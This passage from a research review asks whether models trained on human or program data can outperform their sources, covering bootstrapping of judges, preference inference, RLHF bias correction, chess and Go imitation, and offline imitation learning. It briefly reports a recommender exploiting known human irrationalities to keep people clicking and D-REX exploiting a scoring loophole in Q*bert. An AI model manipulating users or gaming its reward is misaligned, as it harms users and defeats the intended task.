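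### How large the effect is

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) later concluded that copying judges with a model improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (J. Scott Armstrong, 2001) cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions.

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled almost 320,000 individual judgments from 259 tasks in 78 papers. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks.) The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and that of the models copying them was 0.64. The best weighted sum averaged 0.79 (Re, the outcomes' predictability), so copying the judges closed a little over a third of the gap.

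The gain from copying was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. The average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that more of the experts' departures from a simple rule were informed. The gain was also smaller when judges had to find the clues themselves (0.05) than when researchers provided them (0.10). Judges who gather the evidence may respond to things that nobody writes down, and a formula can't copy those responses without that information.

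A newer analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), left out studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, because people rarely get either at work. Copies were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but this difference may not be due to expertise, because the margins of error overlapped and the two groups mostly did different tasks. Two studies tested both groups on the same task. One, on forecasting temperature and rain, found no gain from copying. In the other, on estimating people's IQ from their inkblot tests, the copies did worse than both the clinicians and the students they were modeled on.

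If the pattern does hold, removing inconsistency helps least when the model copies experts, which is the case that matters most for beating the best humans. Experts depart from a rule partly because of skill, while novices' departures are mostly noise. Separating the skill from the noise requires data on outcomes.

### When no outcome settles the matter

Goldberg proposed copying judges for situations where outcomes are unavailable, but he could test it only where outcomes were known. Many important judgments have no agreed outcome. Suppose a criminal court judge usually gives two years for a certain kind of burglary and one day gives six months. The judge may have been in a good mood, or may have seen a reason for mercy that the file does not mention. Goldberg could use the diagnoses to check whether his psychologists' departures from their usual judgments reflected knowledge. In the judge's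 case, whether the burglar reoffends can settle part of the question, but it can't show whether six months was just.

If the judge saw the same file a year later and again gave six months, that would suggest a settled reason, because a passing mood is unlikely to recur. But the reason could be compassion or prejudice, and we couldn't tell which from the sentences alone.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this point in 2018, in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe a person's behaviour as the product of what the person wants and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and may do so badly. An observer sees only the actions. Many pairs of wants and planners produce the same actions, so no amount of observation can single out the true pair.

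A patient's choice of treatment may depend on whether the doctor quotes its survival rate or its mortality rate. The natural explanation is that the patient wants to live and the wording caused a mistake. But the patient might be perfectly rational and value treatments that are described positively. Or the patient might have the opposite preferences and be perfectly irrational, always choosing the option they consider worst. All three accounts predict the same choices, now and in every future case.

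Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually settle such ties, doesn't work here. Given any complete description of what a person does, it takes only a few more words to add "and that is exactly what they want". The realistic account has to specify which actions are mistakes and why, so it is likely to be longer. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer it, and may favour an absurd account instead. Choosing the realistic account requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and that assumption has to come from outside the record of behaviour.

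This limits what removal can do. In the multiplication example, a calculator could identify the wrong answer. A developer who wants to delete human biases from a model and keep human values also needs a way to tell them apart, and the training data alone can't provide one. Even Goldberg's method depends on an assumption from outside the data, that people would rather be consistent. This is easy to accept when they are diagnosing patients, but less obvious when they are deciding whether to show mercy.

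Having a list of human biases would also be risky. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) summarises Stuart Armstrong's work with Rebecca Gorman on a simplified recommendation system given different amounts of information about people. If the system mistakes irrational habits for values, it will cater to them, but if it knows which habits are irrational, it can exploit them, for example by keeping people clicking without giving them anything they value. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, however powerful or well-intentioned the AI is. They would rather have it learn values directly than learn biases first and work out the values from behaviour, though learning values directly requires some source of information about them other than behaviour.

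### Can people recognise their own errors?

One such source is people's own judgments after they reconsider. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who follows this argument can see the mistake without checking any outcome.

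This is a good reply to the claim that bias and preference cannot be separated in practice, but it does not refute the theorem. What people say on reflection is also behaviour, and trusting it over their first answer assumes that it better reflects what they want. Most people would accept that assumption for the Linda problem, because the correction rests on a rule of probability they already accept.

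Reflection is less decisive elsewhere. It can show the patient that the two choices about the treatment conflict, but not whether to accept or refuse the treatment. Two thoughtful people may also disagree more after reflecting on the same moral question. And reflection can only correct errors that people can notice. If nearly everyone in a society shares a moral mistake, their considered opinions may contain it too.

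A model could be better than humans at ethics in at least three ways. The most modest is to apply a person's own principles more consistently than the person does, much as Goldberg's formulas did. A more ambitious one is to reach conclusions that people of many different views would accept after hearing the arguments, and to do so more reliably than any one of those people. The third is to have moral insight beyond all its sources combined. This would be harder to recognise, because the model's conclusions might at first look the same as errors. People could judge them only by following the model's reasons, which works only if they can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

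Some improvements don't depend on settling whose values are right. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and separately asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point mattered, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the points equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the standard one and less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it. The new bullet was better than the old one however anyone weighted the points the two sides had raised. A model could be better than humans at policy in this sense by finding options that everyone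 involved prefers to the current one, though this doesn't help once every remaining option involves a trade-off.

### Correcting for raters' biases in training

This problem arises in practice in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of post-training. Human raters choose the better of two answers to a question. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If raters consistently prefer biased answers, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores.

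Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number β measures the rater's reliability. If the scores differ by 2, a β of 1 gives an 88% chance of choosing the better answer, while a β of 0.1 gives only 55%. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison, which treats all mistakes as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead sets β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates how likely it is that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the higher the estimate, the lower the β. When β is close to zero, that choice has almost no effect on the reward model.

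The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. In the training data, simulated raters chose the biased answer to each question three times as often as the sound one. Before this training, a small model, Mistral-7B, gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on the biased choices lowered that to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

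The fall to 1.8% happened because training amplified a shared error. A perfect imitator of these raters would have given the sound answer 25% of the time, but training for the highest reward pushed the model towards the majority's choice, much as a low temperature does. Adjusting β gave more weight to the minority's better choices. The resulting model was far more accurate than its raters, and more accurate than a majority vote among them, which would always have been wrong.

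The selection information came mostly from the language model used to detect bias, another version of Mistral-7B that correctly picked the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. It was systematically wrong about some kinds of bias, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to decide whether to reverse its choices. These decisions supply at most 29 bits, one per kind of bias, so a model of the same size as the learner must already have contained most of the knowledge needed to spot the errors. The researchers also used labelled examples to choose how sharply β should fall.

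The method barely worked where the detector was poor. Compared with ordinary training, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. The results of a second, smaller test were consistent with this, but it had only 21 test questions and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

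These results show that a model can learn better judgment than its raters showed if something else can identify their mistakes. They are weaker evidence about real raters, because real biases are unlikely to follow a fixed ratio and every question in the experiment had a known right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. They argue that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

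That defence is strongest for errors of logic and probability, such as the one about Linda. It is weaker for *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to care little more about many victims than about a few, which Horter and colleagues also list as a bias. Someone who gives more to save one local child than to save a thousand strangers abroad may not grasp the numbers, or may believe that people owe more to their neighbours. Training with a detector that marks this choice as biased would teach the model to take one side of a moral disagreement.

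## Models trained on experts of known, limited skill

Chess avoids disputes about values because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Each player's skill is also measured, because Lichess, a free chess website, gives players ratings that rise with wins and fall with losses. Under the usual rating formula, a player scores about 76% against an opponent rated 200 points lower and about 95% against one rated 500 points lower, counting a draw as half a win. If a model learns only from players below a certain rating and then plays above that rating, it has surpassed its best source.

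### The capped-rating experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on transformers they called ChessFormers, which had 50 million weights. The training data came from about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023. They trained three models, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned to predict the next character in games written in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The data didn't include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings, so the models had to infer where the pieces stood from the text alone.

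Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program, rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. The model had five tries at producing a legal move and lost the game if all five failed. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives the first model's rating as about 1450. They passed their caps only at low temperatures, as Propositions 1 and 2 predict. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

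To find out what had improved, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that the 1000-capped model played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of the model's moves, about 38 per game, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Stockfish's best move | One of Stockfish's five best | Average chance of winning |
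|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

The average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move came largely from a small share of positions, and in some of these the chance of winning rose by more than 5 points. In one example, White has pinned a black rook against the black queen, and Black loses heavily unless the rook moves to one particular square. At temperature 1 the model often plays something else, but as the temperature falls it settles on the right move. Some concentration of gains is inevitable, because most moves barely change the result when a game is already won or lost.

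Even at the lowest temperature, the model missed Stockfish's best move 70% of the time. It was still an amateur, but it played better than its sources because it made fewer of their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that they found no evidence of "novel abstract reasoning". A large group of 1000-rated players voting on every move might also have reached 1500, so the result does not show that the model was better than all its sources combined.

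### Why the third model stalled

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. If so, 1500-rated players' games contain less random error for a low temperature to remove.

They tested this by measuring how much players' choices varied, using *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if everyone plays the same move in a position and 1 if every legal move is equally common. They took a million games from each dataset and used the positions with more than 100 recorded moves. As they had predicted, the average entropy fell as the rating cap rose.

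This is only weak support, because entropy reflects players' preferences as well as their errors. Positions this common come mostly from openings and endgames, and players may choose different openings because several are good.

The models' own limits could explain the pattern just as well. All three were the same size, two of them ended near 1500, and the third did not get past it. Perhaps a model this small can't play much better than 1500 from notation alone. Training a larger model on the same capped games would help separate the two explanations.

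Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which five experts sorted points into ten classes. Each expert used the true rule with random errors added. The learner beat the best expert when these errors were large and the temperature was low. But larger errors made the experts less accurate as well as more diverse, so the simulation does not separate the effects of diversity and weakness either.

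### Experts on invented facts

Abreu and colleagues controlled what each simulated expert knew. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could know the answers from pretraining. Each expert had a fixed chance of knowing any given fact and otherwise believed a false version of it, such as the wrong country for a city. The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into paragraphs of simple sentences and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million of them.

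With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 held various false beliefs. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill denoising*. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works in a language model, but the experts' errors were independent by design, so it can't show how often real writers' errors are independent.

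In a second experiment, on *skill selection*, the experts specialised. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of the facts, with more from some topics than others. They also varied how closely the experts kept to the topics they knew. In the strictest setting, experts never wrote about a topic they knew nothing about, while in the loosest they wrote down 20% of the facts they came across on such topics. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to the topics they knew.

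The third experiment, on *skill generalization*, used two-step questions like the earlier one about who governs a poet's birthplace, where one expert knew the first fact and another knew the second. A larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, learned the single facts almost perfectly. It was also trained on 80,000 two-step examples in which the same expert knew both facts. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that no single expert could answer, compared with 20% for shortcuts such as always giving the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

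Removing errors can fully explain only skill denoising. In skill selection, a low temperature may sharpen the model's answers, but the advantage comes from knowledgeable experts writing more about their own subjects. In skill generalization, the experts wrote nothing false, so there were no errors to remove. The model gained by combining facts, and writing out the intermediate step turned one hard question into two, each of which some expert could answer. In all three experiments, the experts could have found the answers by pooling what they knew, so the models surpassed the best single expert but not the experts' combined knowledge.

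### Chess programs that imitate a chosen level

Some game programs are designed to play like people of a particular strength, which makes them useful as practice partners. The best known is Maia, from the University of Toronto's CSSLab (2020). The original version has nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in a 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999.

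Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, who developed the Maia chess networks, say in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every network plays above the rating band it learned from. They compare the lowest one to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. On Lichess, this network has been rated 1459 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. At other speeds, it has been rated 1510 in rapid, 1520 in bullet and 1582 in classical. These ratings are 260 to 383 points above the top of its band.

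But Maia still makes many human blunders. It predicts the exact move in more than 25% of serious blunders, so weak players' mistakes are not purely random. In one position, the networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. A network trained on 1100-rated players would make the same mistake if it always played the most likely move.

Other habits are specific to individual players. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted a later version of Maia to particular players using 20 games from each, which raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 51.4% to 53.2%. A network trained on a whole group averages over these individual habits, so choosing its most likely move can remove the bad ones.

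*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original. Better prediction does not necessarily mean stronger play, because correctly predicting a blunder counts as a success. Users of CSSLab's *Maia-3* can set the rating it imitates and choose whether it samples its moves or always plays the most likely one.

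### Top moves and sampled moves in Go

That choice makes a large difference in the board game Go. KataGo, a very strong Go program, has a separate network that predicts human moves. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, this network covers players of all ranks and periods. Amateur Go ranks run from about 20 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, set this network to imitate three amateur ranks and matched it against programs of about the same ranks, with 200 games for each combination. A network that played exactly at its chosen rank would win about half of its games.

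| Imitated rank | Opponent | Wins when taking the top move | Wins when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kyu | GNU Go | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| 3 kyu | Pachi | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| 2 dan | Pachi | 96.0% | 24.5% |

Playing the top move instead of sampling raised the rating by roughly 430, 720 and 750 points on a chess-style scale. The opponents' ranks are approximate, so it is uncertain how far each result is from the chosen rank. But the difference between the two methods does not depend on those ranks, because both faced the same opponents.

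Hsueh and Ikeda argue that the top move is strong because it acts as a majority vote, and that sampling is weak because the network learns imperfectly and one terrible move can lose a game. The second reason is not enough by itself, because people of the same rank also make terrible moves, and a perfect imitator would make them equally often. But small errors in the network's probabilities can add up. If the network gives ruinous moves an extra 1% chance on every turn, it will make at least one in 70% of games in which it plays 120 moves.

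A low temperature therefore removes some of the network's own errors as well as its sources' errors. The fairest measure of improvement over the sources is the top-move player's margin over its chosen rank, which is smaller than its margin over the sampling player. Hsueh and Ikeda could bring the win rate close to 50% at all three ranks by lowering the temperature only slightly, to between 0.83 and 0.95.

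They reached those figures after correcting another fault in the imitation. People, especially weaker players, tend to reply near their opponent's last move, and the network did this too rarely. Giving nearby moves more weight improved its prediction accuracy at all nine ranks they tested, including from 40.0% to 46.8% for 16-kyu players. But restoring this human habit lowered the 2-dan network's win rate when playing its top move from 96% to 84%. The other changes in win rate were too small to distinguish from chance.

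### How much of the gain is real?

Some of Maia's advantage may come from a filter on its training data rather than from averaging. CSSLab left out moves by players with less than 30 seconds remaining, because such moves can be close to random. Maia therefore learned from its sources' more careful moves, while the players' ratings also reflect the blunders they made when short of time.

Filtering out hurried moves is still a subtractive edit that uses the clock as its selection information. But it changes what "better than the sources" means, because a 1100-rated player with more time might also play above 1100. The same may apply to the ChessFormers, even though they were trained without clock times. If careful players usually agree on a move and hurried players blunder in different ways, a low temperature will favour the careful move. Time pressure would then be the source of some of the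 removable errors, but the improvement from removing them would still be real.

The ratings may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues rated their Stockfish levels by playing them against Maia on Lichess, then rated the ChessFormers against Stockfish. The 95% margins of error for the Stockfish levels were about 45 to 59 points, and ratings earned against programs may differ systematically from ratings earned against people. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a chess model earned a significantly higher Lichess rating when it played only people than when it played mostly other programs. If the ChessFormers are similar, their ratings are too low.

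A large test against people shows how much the opponents matter. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million blitz games by players of all levels. Allie has 355 million weights and takes as input the rating it should imitate. Several versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table gives the rating implied by each program's results.

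| Program | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Allie, sampling at its opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move at level 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Maia, network nearest its opponent's level | 1251 | 2138 |

The top-move version of Allie appears 461 points stronger against strong opponents than against weak ones, with the same settings. When a program beats weak players almost every time, those games don't measure how much stronger it is. Maia's result against 1100-rated players is also about 200 points below the blitz rating of its lowest network on Lichess. That result puts Maia only about 50 points above the top of its training band.

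Errors of this size could account for much of the 200-point gain of the ChessFormer capped at 1300, but are less likely to account for the whole 500-point gain of the one capped at 1000. They can't explain the differences between temperatures, since each model faced the same opponents at every temperature. The rule on illegal moves should, if anything, favour high temperatures, because five tries at temperature 0.001 will usually give the same move each time.

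### Why gains shrink as the sources improve

The version of Allie that samples its moves played about as well as the 1100-rated players it imitated, but 364 points below the 2500-rated ones. Always choosing the most likely move, which is equivalent to setting the temperature to zero, narrowed that gap to 240 points.

Part of the reason is that strong players' moves contain less random error to remove. *UniMaia* (2026), another model of human chess, generally predicted higher-rated players more accurately because their games are less random. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weaker players' moves are so inconsistent that accuracy levels off at around 50%. In the studies of human judges, copies likewise improved much less on experts than on novices.

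For Allie, though, imperfect imitation seems to matter more. Strong players calculate many moves ahead, while the network must choose a move without trying out continuations. A low temperature can't supply calculations the network hasn't learned. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues made an additive change, a search through possible continuations, Allie performed at 2528 against the same class of opponents.

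Removing flaws also appears to help when the source players are moderately skilled. Maia's highest-level network learned from players rated 1900–1999 and performed at 2138 against 2500-rated opponents, at least 139 points above its sources. In Go, playing the top move helped a network imitating 2-dan players at least as much as one imitating 8-kyu players.

Better networks may therefore raise the limit without better games to learn from. Monroe and colleagues found that increasing the size of Maia-3 improved its predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. For very strong players, it was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier models without search. A network that imitated 2500-rated players closely enough could play near their level, and always choosing its top move might then make it stronger than they are.

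## Imitation and learning from fixed recordings in control tasks

Imperfect imitation can do even more damage when a model drives a car or moves a robot arm, because one wrong action can lead to situations its sources never faced. The usual way to copy a source in such *control tasks* is *behaviour cloning*, in which a model learns from recordings to predict the source's next action. Clones often perform worse than their sources. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) cloned partly trained programs in two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. The clones scored below their sources' average in six of the nine.

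### How small errors grow

A careful driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of steering back. If a model trained to imitate these recordings drifts slightly, it reaches situations they don't cover, where it is more likely to make another error. Sampling at a lower temperature doesn't solve this, because the model's most likely action in an unfamiliar situation is still a guess.

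Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much a clone's errors can compound. If a clone errs with probability ε per step in the situations its source met, the task lasts T steps, and the penalty per step is at most 1, the clone's total penalty can exceed the source's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the first error can come at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, every later step goes wrong too. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a run would average 0.1 errors if they were isolated, but 4.9 if the first error ruined every later step. At 200 steps, the second average rises to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

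More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a clone to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes.

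The proposed solution, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the clone drive while the expert gives the correct steering for each situation the clone reaches. The clone then trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart never fell off the track.

With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches and u is the most that one error can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than T². If a single error is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning.

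DAgger adds to the training data by having the expert label situations missing from the original recordings. But those labels only show what the expert would do, so the guarantee is that the learner will perform close to the expert's level, not above it.

### Dropping, weighting and joining episodes

Often the source is no longer available to answer questions, but the recordings may still include rewards, such as points in a game or whether a robot picked up an object. The simplest way to use these rewards is *filtered cloning*, which keeps only the best-scoring episodes (complete runs of the task) and trains the model to imitate them. DeepMind filtered human replays in a similar way when it built AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II.

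Filtering has a cost, which Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, make precise. Leaving out minor factors, they show that a clone falls short of the best possible performance by at most about

(C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N

where H is the effective length of the task, S the number of possible situations and N the number of recorded steps. C measures how poorly the recordings cover what an ideal player would do, and it equals 1 if an ideal player made them. The first term is the cost of copying flawed sources, which more data of the same quality doesn't reduce. The second is the cost of situations missing from the recordings. Dropping bad episodes can lower C, but keeping only a tenth of the data makes the second term ten times as large.

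A less wasteful method keeps every episode and gives more weight to actions that turned out better than the source's usual result in the same situation. The new probabilities have the same form as Li and Liu's formula for reinforcement learning, so an action that no source ever took keeps a probability of zero.

Good stretches of different episodes can also combine into something better than any whole episode. Suppose a robot has to cross a grid, and the recordings contain two routes that meet only at the start, a central square and the goal. Route A takes 4 moves to reach the central square and 8 more to reach the goal. Route B takes 8 moves to reach the square and 4 more to reach the goal. The first part of A and the second part of B make a route of 8 moves. Filtering can't improve on the recordings, because both routes take 12 moves. A clone that chooses between them at random at the start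 and again at the central square also averages 12.

*Offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from fixed recordings, can find this route by working backwards from the goal. It values each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. The shortest route from the central square to the goal takes 4 moves, so a route that starts along A takes 4 + 4 = 8 moves and one that starts along B takes 8 + 4 = 12.

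Weighting actions by their usual results would also find the 8-move route here, but it can fail in slightly harder cases. Suppose three-quarters of the recorded visits to the central square continue along A's slow half, and a third route avoids the square and takes 10 moves. Heading straight for the square then takes 4 + 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 11 moves on average in the recordings, so the 10-move route gets more weight. A second round of weighting corrects this by accounting for the improved choice at the central square.

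The joined route is better than the best source's route, but it isn't beyond all the sources combined, because comparing their routes would have revealed it. Finding it depends on recognising that two episodes passed through the same situation, which is easy on a grid and much harder with camera images.

### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Offline reinforcement learning may overrate an action that rarely appears in the recordings, and without new practice nothing exposes the mistake. *Conservative* methods therefore subtract a penalty from an action's value, with larger penalties for actions that appear less often.

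Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than cloning in the worst case if an ideal expert made the recordings and the task has no helpful structure. Offline reinforcement learning can gain an advantage if the robot starts from different positions than in the recordings, or if only a few moments are critical, such as passing through a doorway, and many actions are good enough the rest of the time.

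The theory predicts a larger advantage on long tasks when the recordings contain mistakes as well as good behaviour. If they cover the situations an ideal player would visit, the shortfall can grow with the square root of the task's length, so making a task four times as long doubles the shortfall, while the bound for cloning quadruples. The researchers tested this on simulated robot arms, using equal amounts of data from an expert program and from a noisy version of it that often failed. The table shows the success rates.

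| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Filtering out the failed attempts would have removed much of what produced the improvement. Failures show which actions to avoid, and some also show how to get back on course. However, the learner was compared with clones of the expert program, not with the program itself, so the result doesn't show that the learner surpassed its source.

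The advantage also depends on careful tuning. The untuned method scored below cloning in nine of 11 tests on expert recordings. Tuning it, which required no new practice, put it ahead in eight. Cloning still scored higher on recordings of people opening a door with a robot hand, 86% to 79%, though the margins of error overlapped.

### Inferring what the sources were trying to do

Many recordings contain no rewards. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead used a ranking of episodes from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to score each moment so that higher-ranked episodes get higher totals, using the same logistic formula that developers use for reward models. A new program then practises the task to maximise this score.

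T-REX was tested on eight Atari games, with 12 recorded episodes per game from partly trained programs. Counting the best of three training runs, it beat the best recorded episode in seven games and more than doubled that episode's score in four. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best episode. In Hero, the one game where it fell short, it scored zero, against 13,235.

Ranking 12 episodes provides at most 29 bits of information. The ranking gave the new program a goal, and most of its skill came from practising for 50 million frames. In Q*bert, the program learned to score by luring an enemy off the edge, which never happened in the recordings. T-REX also worked with inaccurate rankings. When paid workers compared the episodes, they were right about only 63–88% of the pairs, but the program still outperformed its source in five of the eight games.

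D-REX, the method in Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper, needs no human rankings. It clones the source and then replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones. It assumes that more noise means worse play, so it ranks the clone's episodes by the amount of noise. D-REX beat the best recorded episode in eight of nine tasks, although in Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where it averaged −9.5 and the best recorded episode scored 14.

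Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. D-REX avoids this problem by assuming that random actions make performance worse, which is reasonable if the source plays better than chance. But noise disrupts consistent bad habits as well as good ones, so D-REX could learn a consistent error as part of the goal.

The paper also proves that the new program will beat the source's average if the source falls short of ideal play by more than the program's own shortfall in practice plus 2e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error in the inferred reward and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the guarantee requires the source to be at least 2 points below ideal play. Weak sources are therefore easier to surpass, as in the chess and human-judgment studies.

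Practice alone is not enough. A method called GAIL also practises in the simulator, but its reward is for resembling the source. In the T-REX experiments, it beat the average recorded episode in only one of the eight games. The methods differ in what they add to the recorded behaviour:

| Method | Added information | New practice |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | A score for each episode | None |
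| Offline reinforcement learning | Rewards recorded with the actions | None |
| DAgger | New labels from the source | The learner's own attempts |
| T-REX | A ranking of episodes | Millions of frames in a simulator |
| D-REX | An assumption that noise makes play worse | Millions of frames in a simulator |

### Adding practice and real rewards

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) trained a program on recordings of play and the game's real score. The recordings showed the game situations but not the player's actions, so the program inferred the actions from its own experience. It relied less on the recorded player when it estimated that its own choices would do better. In four of five simplified Atari games, it scored 24–130% more than DQN, a standard reinforcement learning program, with the same amount of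 practice.

In three of the games, the new program also far outscored its source, while three imitation methods did not surpass theirs. The comparison was uneven because those methods didn't receive the real score. The sources were DQN programs whose training had stopped early, so practice alone could have surpassed them too, but the recordings made learning faster.

*π\*0.6* (2025) introduced RECAP, a method that improves a robot model using its own attempts and corrections from experts. According to *ExToken* (2026), a second network first estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. The robot model then trains on the actions labeled with these estimates, so that it can later produce actions like the better ones. RECAP more than doubled the number of espresso tasks and varied laundry tasks that the robot completed per hour.

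Unlike a filter, this approach can learn from bad actions without repeating them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, includes a comparison that uses a version of RECAP in which only the top 30% of moments are marked as good. According to *WCM* (2026), a model trained only by imitation was slow, partly because it often paused and made tiny movements, and RECAP made it smoother and more successful. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned model of the world raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. These studies compare the robots' results with those of imitation-trained models, not with those of the people who guided the robots.

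### Where discarding bad data stops

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a nearly perfect filter in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They mixed recordings from a good program and a poor one on four simulated robot tasks. In the harder version, only 5–15% of each simulated source's actions came from the good program. On a four-legged robot, GAIL scored 1,440 after training on all the actions and 5,542 after training on only the good ones.

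Judging from the mean and spread of the recorded scores, the good program averaged about 6,800. Filtering therefore recovered most of its ability, but not all. GAIL scored below the good program on all four tasks, even with a perfect filter and practice in the simulator.

Pan and colleagues also found the good actions with very little outside help. Their method learns to tell which source an action came from, which separates good actions from bad when the sources differ in skill. An expert then has to say which group is good, and a single one-bit answer was enough. Real sources would be harder to sort because they don't just switch between one good program and one poor one.

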